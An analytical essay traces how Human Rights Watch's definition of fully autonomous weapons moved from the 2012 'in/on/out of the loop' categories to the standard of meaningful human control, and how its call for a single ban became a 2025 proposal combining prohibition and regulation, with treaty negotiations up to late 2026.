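Human Rights Watch had moved the three loop categories into a footnote by April 2015, and a year later it was defining the weapons without them. Its new test was whether humans have meaningful control over the use of force. It still worried about supervisors who can't really supervise. It later stopped asking for a single ban, and by 2025 it wanted a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

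### From the summary to a footnote

The first change was the addition of the word "meaningful". In May 2014, Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* described fully autonomous weapons as able to select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement", and its *Shaking the Foundations* used the phrase "without meaningful human intervention". The adjective covered much of what the limited-supervision rule had covered, because a soldier with half a second to press a button takes part in the attack without meaningfully affecting it.

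That May, states in the Convention on Conventional Weapons also held their first meeting of experts on the subject. Human Rights Watch (2014) told them that humans should always have meaningful control over the decision to target and kill in any individual attack on people. It left the experts to define "meaningful human control," a task it called perfectly suited to them.

Human Rights Watch used the loop categories again in *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report on who would answer for an unlawful killing by a robot. The main text defines fully autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control" and adds that they would have no "human in the loop". Footnote 3 repeats the three definitions of 2012 almost word for word. It also repeats that fully autonomous weapons include those with a human on the loop if supervision is so limited that they are "effectively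 'out of the loop'", a point the main text leaves out.

A year later, the new phrase had replaced the categories altogether in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for diplomats. The table compares the definitions up to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a report on autonomous weapons and human rights law, and its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations.

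| Date | Publication | What makes a weapon (fully) autonomous | Place of the loop categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | *Losing Humanity* | It is out of the loop, or on the loop with very limited supervision | All three, in the summary |
| May 2014 | *Advancing the Debate* | It selects and fires on targets "without meaningful human involvement" | Not part of the definition |
| May 2014 | *Shaking the Foundations* | It identifies and fires on targets "without meaningful human intervention" | Only a remark that no human would be "in the loop" |
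| April 2015 | *Mind the Gap* | It selects and engages targets "without meaningful human control" | All three, with the limited-supervision rule, in a footnote |
| April 2016 | Memorandum on meaningful human control | The same | Not part of the definition |
| December 2016 | *Making the Case* | It selects and engages targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks" | Not part of the definition |
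| April 2025 | *A Hazard to Human Rights* | It selects and engages targets based on sensor processing "rather than human inputs" | Not part of the definition |
| June 2026 | Briefing on military AI | It selects and engages targets "without human intervention" | Not part of the definition |

The last two definitions no longer include the word "meaningful". In 2016 a weapon counted as fully autonomous if it lacked meaningful human control, so banning such weapons was the same as requiring that control. By 2025 Human Rights Watch used "autonomous" to describe how a weapon works, whether or not it is under meaningful human control, and used meaningful human control to decide which autonomous weapons a treaty should ban.

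Human Rights Watch did not explain in the 2016 memorandum why it had stopped using the categories. The reasons it gives there for requiring human control are largely its old reasons for the ban: people can exercise moral judgement, apply the laws of war and answer for their mistakes.

The most likely explanation is that diplomats had already taken up the new phrase, and a lobbying group has good reason to use words that delegates already accept. By Human Rights Watch's (2015) count, nearly two-thirds of the government statements on one morning of the April 2015 meeting cited the need for meaningful human control. It later counted at least nine states that had mentioned some form of human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 in 2015. Article 36, a British group that had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was also pressing for the concept, and in November 2015 Human Rights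 Watch (2015) urged states to put it at the center of their talks.

Counting these states together overstates their agreement, since some of them spoke of "appropriate" or "effective" control. The United States and Israel preferred "appropriate human judgment". Israel argued that people already exercise such judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon, which would make a further requirement unnecessary. A Harpy would probably meet that standard, because people designed it to attack radars and chose where to send it.

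### The UN rapporteur's definition

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who called for national moratoria in 2013, used a broader definition than Human Rights Watch. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* defined lethal autonomous robotics as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further human intervention".

A sentry gun that fires unless a soldier stops it can select a target and shoot without further human intervention. On this reading, the definition covers the gun whether the soldier has three seconds or a full minute to stop it. The definition therefore covers a weapon with a nominal override without anyone having to decide that its supervisor is effectively out of the loop, but it also covers well-supervised weapons, which the 2012 rule did not cover. A government could answer that a weapon built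 to let a human intervene does not operate "without" human intervention, and then the quality of the override would matter again.

By 2016 the UN rapporteurs on extrajudicial killing and on peaceful assembly had adopted the newer language too. The memorandum quotes their joint recommendation to prohibit autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". "Require" refers to what a weapon can do rather than how its owner uses it, so a Super aEgis II with an unsupervised mode doesn't require human control, even if its owner has never used that mode.

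### What meaningful control kept and what it changed

The new standard kept the central idea of the limited-supervision rule, that a person with formal authority over a weapon may have no real power over it. In the 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch preferred "control" to "judgment" partly because control is more likely to let people reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. In 2025 it listed the operator's ability to intervene as a component of meaningful control. A gun that fires three seconds after showing a soldier its target would fail both the old rule and the new standard if the soldier needs five seconds to intervene.

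But the new standard of "meaningful human control" also covers weapons that wait for a command, which the 2012 rule, as worded on page 2, did not. Nothing in the phrase limits it to supervisors, so an operator who approves every target without looking would also fail the standard.

Having time is no longer enough either. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that operators must understand how the system works, and that it should be predictable and reliable. Suppose a soldier has ten minutes and an excellent picture of a truck, but doesn't know why the software marked it as hostile. The 2012 examples of poor supervision involved too little time or too many aircraft, so they don't cover this problem. The 2025 components cover it and fit newer software better, since that software may find patterns that no operator can see on a screen.

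The third group of components limits the area and time in which the weapon operates and the types of target it may attack. These limits help with the hypothetical system of 40 aircraft, which under the 2012 rule seemed to move in and out of the prohibited class with each mission. A treaty based on the 2025 components could let an army own the aircraft but restrict their use to empty seas.

These limits are in tension with what Human Rights Watch had said about individual attacks. In 2016 it insisted that humans must control each attack, "not simply overall operations". It rejected the view that control during design and deployment is enough, because programmers can't predict how complex software will behave in every situation. But in 2025 it described autonomous weapons as firing "without approval or review" by an operator. Some of these weapons would remain legal under meaningful human control,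 though it is hard to see how anyone could control an attack without approving or reviewing it.

One answer is that narrow enough limits turn the launch into a decision about a single attack. If a navy sends a drone to a small patch of open water that contains one enemy warship, and the drone shuts down after ten minutes, the officer who launches it has more or less chosen the target. The officer has chosen very little if the drone can search a whole province for a day. Most real missions would fall between the two, and the list of components doesn't settle how narrow the limits have to be, or whether tight limits can make up for an operator who can't intervene.

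So the threshold that the 2012 report lacked was still undefined. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in the memorandum that states would have to agree on a clear, shared definition before the standard could be useful. It also quoted the Czech Republic's remark that the challenging part was to establish what meaningful human control "would entail".

In December 2016 Human Rights Watch defended leaving the detailed definition of human control for later, pointing out that negotiators of earlier treaties had settled such definitions last. Work on the cluster munitions treaty began with a commitment to prohibit cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and states decided which ones those were only in the final negotiations. This is a good reply to governments that refuse to start talking until they have a definition, but it is less help to an engineer who has to choose a delay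 for a sentry gun now. Cluster munitions were also physical objects whose parts negotiators could count, whereas control depends partly on the person using the weapon.

### Older rules about control

Human Rights Watch found some precedents for a law on human control of weapons, the best of which concern mines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. A Canadian official explained that a soldier using a remote-controlled mine assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision. In the terms of *Losing Humanity*, the banned mines are out-of-the-loop weapons and the permitted ones are in-the-loop weapons.

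The treaty covers a Claymore, a mine that sprays metal fragments in one direction, when a soldier attaches a tripwire to it but not when a soldier sets it off by command. Negotiators of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise forbid only the unsupervised mode of the Super aEgis II. Enforcement would be harder, though, because an inspector can see a tripwire but can't see a software setting from outside.

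The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. A similar rule for supervised weapons might require a drone to stop attacking within a few seconds of losing contact with its operator. The one-hour limit was as arbitrary as the 400-gram threshold in the St. Petersburg Declaration, but a shipbuilder or an admiral could tell whether a mine complied.

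The comparison with biological and chemical weapons is weaker. Human Rights Watch noted that people can't control where germs and gas go after release. A soldier who releases gas may know whom it is meant for, but the wind can carry it to others. With an autonomous weapon, the worry is that nobody chose the victim. Both involve a loss of control, but better supervision could help only with autonomous weapons.

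Human Rights Watch also drew on court cases about who is responsible for a crime. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, and had selected targets and planned operations for them. The court still ruled that the United States lacked the "effective control" that would have made it responsible for the rebels' unlawful acts. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the court said that a state must control the specific operation, not just have general influence over the group. Human Rights Watch argued that control over weapons should likewise extend to individual attacks.

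A related rule makes commanders liable for crimes they fail to prevent or punish. The international tribunal for Rwanda described the test as the "material ability to control the actions of subordinates". Like the limited-supervision rule, this test distinguishes real power from formal authority. The soldier with three seconds is authorized to stop the gun but doesn't have the material ability to do so.

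But courts use these tests to decide whom to blame after a crime, and under them a commander with less control is less likely to be liable. An army could then escape blame by giving its operators no real power. Human Rights Watch answered that if the law required meaningful control, a court could punish a commander for using a weapon without it, even if the weapon had killed no one unlawfully. Whoever sent up the 40 aircraft over the city with one operator would then be to blame.

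### From one ban to bans and regulation

In 2015 and 2016 Human Rights Watch argued firmly against regulating the weapons instead of banning them. Some critics wanted to allow them in certain places or for certain purposes. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch replied that an army in trouble would be tempted to ignore the limits, and that a repressive government could alter any programmed restrictions. A ban would make every use illegal, while regulation would require outsiders to investigate each use and argue about questions such as what counts as a populated area.

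The campaign still asked for a single ban in 2018. Wareham's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delivered on the campaign's behalf on 9 April, described its aim as banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Four days later, Wareham told the same meeting that states had to agree on what counts as acceptable human control and should prohibit weapons below that level. This was still a call for prohibition, but it now implied that some weapons would meet the required level of control. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019) lists another report, from August 2018, whose title calls for a ban on "killer robots".

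By April 2025 Human Rights Watch was asking for a treaty with three parts:

- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and on those that target people;
- rules to ensure that people keep meaningful control over all other autonomous weapons.

Others had already proposed combining bans with regulation. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE 2023) published a committee's proposal for "an intermediate solution" between an outright ban and no regulation. The committee wanted states to recognize that existing law prohibits lethal weapons that select and kill targets without any meaningful human control, and to write rules for partially autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch agreed with combining prohibition and regulation but thought the prohibition needed a new treaty.

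Some change of this kind was almost unavoidable once the definition of "autonomous" widened to cover every weapon that picks its targets by sensor, because a total ban would then have included missile defenses that Human Rights Watch had never wanted to forbid. Its 2025 report named Iron Dome and Phalanx among existing systems "with varying degrees of autonomy" and said that the treaty should cover all autonomous weapons, with the strictest rules for the most problematic ones. Because such a treaty could cover Phalanx without banning it, Human Rights Watch no longer had to argue that the gun was merely automatic, as it had still done in December 2016.

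Human Rights Watch also reclassified the Harpy. In 2012 it listed the weapon as a precursor whose users kept control over lethal decisions, but in the 2026 briefing it gave the Harpy as an example of an autonomous weapon.

Government support probably mattered too. By late 2016, fourteen states had explicitly backed a ban. In 2025, Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 that supported negotiating a binding treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a government gives up less by agreeing to negotiate than by endorsing a ban, but a campaign that wants a treaty would still find it hard to ignore the larger number.

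The next table shows how the 2012 and 2025 proposals would probably treat some of the weapons in earlier examples.

| Weapon | 2012 proposal | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun that shoots people unless a soldier stops it within three seconds | Banned | Banned, because it targets people |
| The same gun with a one-minute delay and an attentive soldier | Allowed | Probably banned for the same reason |
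| 40 aircraft hunting tanks over a city with one operator | Banned | Banned if their design rules out meaningful control, otherwise not allowed to fly this mission |
| The same aircraft hunting warships on an empty sea | Allowed | Allowed within limits on area, time and targets |
| C-RAM firing at mortar shells | Left out as an "automatic" system | Covered, but probably regulated and not banned |

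The 2025 proposal makes the limited-supervision rule almost unnecessary for guns that shoot people. It bans both sentry guns, so nobody has to measure how well the soldier supervises them. This ban is close to the "man in the loop" rule that Tom Malinowski preferred in 2013. There is some doubt about whether it covers the gun with the one-minute delay. If autonomous weapons are defined as firing without "approval or review", the gun's owner could argue that the attentive soldier reviews every shot.

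The quality of supervision still matters for weapons that attack objects. Human Rights Watch explained the ban on targeting people by referring to machines that recognize a person from signs such as weight, heat or sound. The ban would apparently not cover a drone that recognizes trucks, even though trucks have drivers. Malinowski had wanted a human to approve an attack on a submarine because civilians might be aboard. Under the 2025 proposal, a truck driver's protection is less certain and depends on what the regulations require.

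The 2015 objections also still apply to the regulated weapons. An army could lift a limit on where its truck-hunting drones may fly, and a software update might enable them to recognize people. Human Rights Watch reduces this danger in its new proposal by banning the weapons it considers worst, but it accepts some of the risk it once used as an argument against regulation.

### When a person approves what software recommends

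By 2026 armies were using software to recommend targets to people, who then ordered the attacks. Under the 2012 definitions, a weapon fired this way counts as in-the-loop, and Human Rights Watch still does not call such software an autonomous weapon. But its June 2026 briefing asked states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated", extending the concern behind the limited-supervision rule to people who give commands.

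Its main example was Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. According to *+972 Magazine*, Lavender flagged tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person before a strike, often checking only that the target was male, although they knew the system made mistakes. One officer reportedly described his role as a rubber stamp, the phrase Jeffrey Thurnher had used in 2012 to warn against poor oversight.

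If this reporting is accurate, a human ordered every strike but this protected very few people, which is exactly the case the three categories handled badly. Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states can ensure, among other things, that the speed and scale of the systems stay within users' "cognitive capacities". The moratorium is much broader than the 2012 proposal in one respect, since it covers software that does not fire weapons, but it is weaker because it can end.

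Armies must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. In the briefing, Human Rights Watch also argued that an army that chooses a fast method of attack can't use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. A commander who gives one operator 240 proposed attacks an hour has created the limit of 15 seconds for each. The argument works much less well for the crew of a Patriot or C-RAM, because the time they have depends on the enemy's missile.

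### The 2012 definitions in a 2026 critique

The loop phrases have stayed in use longer than the three-category scheme. Human Rights Watch itself noted in the 2026 briefing that a new British targeting system, ASGARD, reportedly operates with a human in the loop. DiNapoli, the US Army lawyer who takes his definitions of all three phrases from *Losing Humanity*, quotes American officials who use them to describe policy. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defense, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop in order to decide "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

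DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop evaluating AI this way. He objects that it is hard to say where a loop begins and ends, and that the phrases set no standard for the quality of human involvement. He also argues that they draw attention away from people who shape a decision earlier, and encourage officials to add a person at the end and consider the problem solved. He thinks loops may still suit isolated, well-defined decisions. For example, a 2024 American policy forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's decisions about nuclear weapons.

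His complaint about standards is valid for the three definitions, as O'Shaughnessy's remark illustrates. Moving people onto the loop might be harmless or disastrous, depending on how long they have to stop an attack. But Human Rights Watch had seen this problem in 2012 and tried to set a standard, though a vague one, in the limited-supervision rule that directly follows the definitions. Writers who copy the definitions without that rule leave out Human Rights Watch's answer to the objection.

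DiNapoli also proposes meaningful human control as a replacement, but he means something different by it than Human Rights Watch did in 2016. He would establish control by various means and at different stages of a system's development and use, and he believes the Pentagon already applies such a standard in "a disjointed form". Human Rights Watch had argued that control at the earlier stages is never enough. Both could support a requirement for meaningful human control and still disagree about whether an officer who launches a Harpy has it.

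### The negotiations

Diplomats have had the same trouble. In May 2025 states held online consultations on the 12 May version of a draft they call the rolling text. The chair had circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed this concept as related to its own. The phrase combines "judgment", which the United States and Israel had preferred, with "control", which campaigners wanted.

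Whether a weakly supervised weapon would fail this standard depends on the context. Half a second to intervene might be appropriate for a gun that fires only at mortar shells, while three seconds might be far too little for one that fires at people near a fence. Judging by context is more sensible than setting one delay for every weapon, but it lets each government argue that its own context requires little supervision. The chair also asked whether direct control is necessary. If states decide that it isn't, choosing the area where a Harpy operates might be enough control, and a supervisor's inability to stop the attack would matter much less.

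Human Rights Watch had meanwhile begun to consider forums outside Geneva. The UN General Assembly held talks in New York that May, and at least two dozen states that have not joined the Convention on Conventional Weapons attended. Human Rights Watch (2025) considered the Assembly more inclusive and more open to concerns about ethics and human rights. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which it distributed at the talks, called for negotiations with clear deadlines and decisions by vote, so that a few opponents could not block a treaty.

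*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. According to the article, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The two-year limit partly meets Human Rights Watch's call for clear deadlines.
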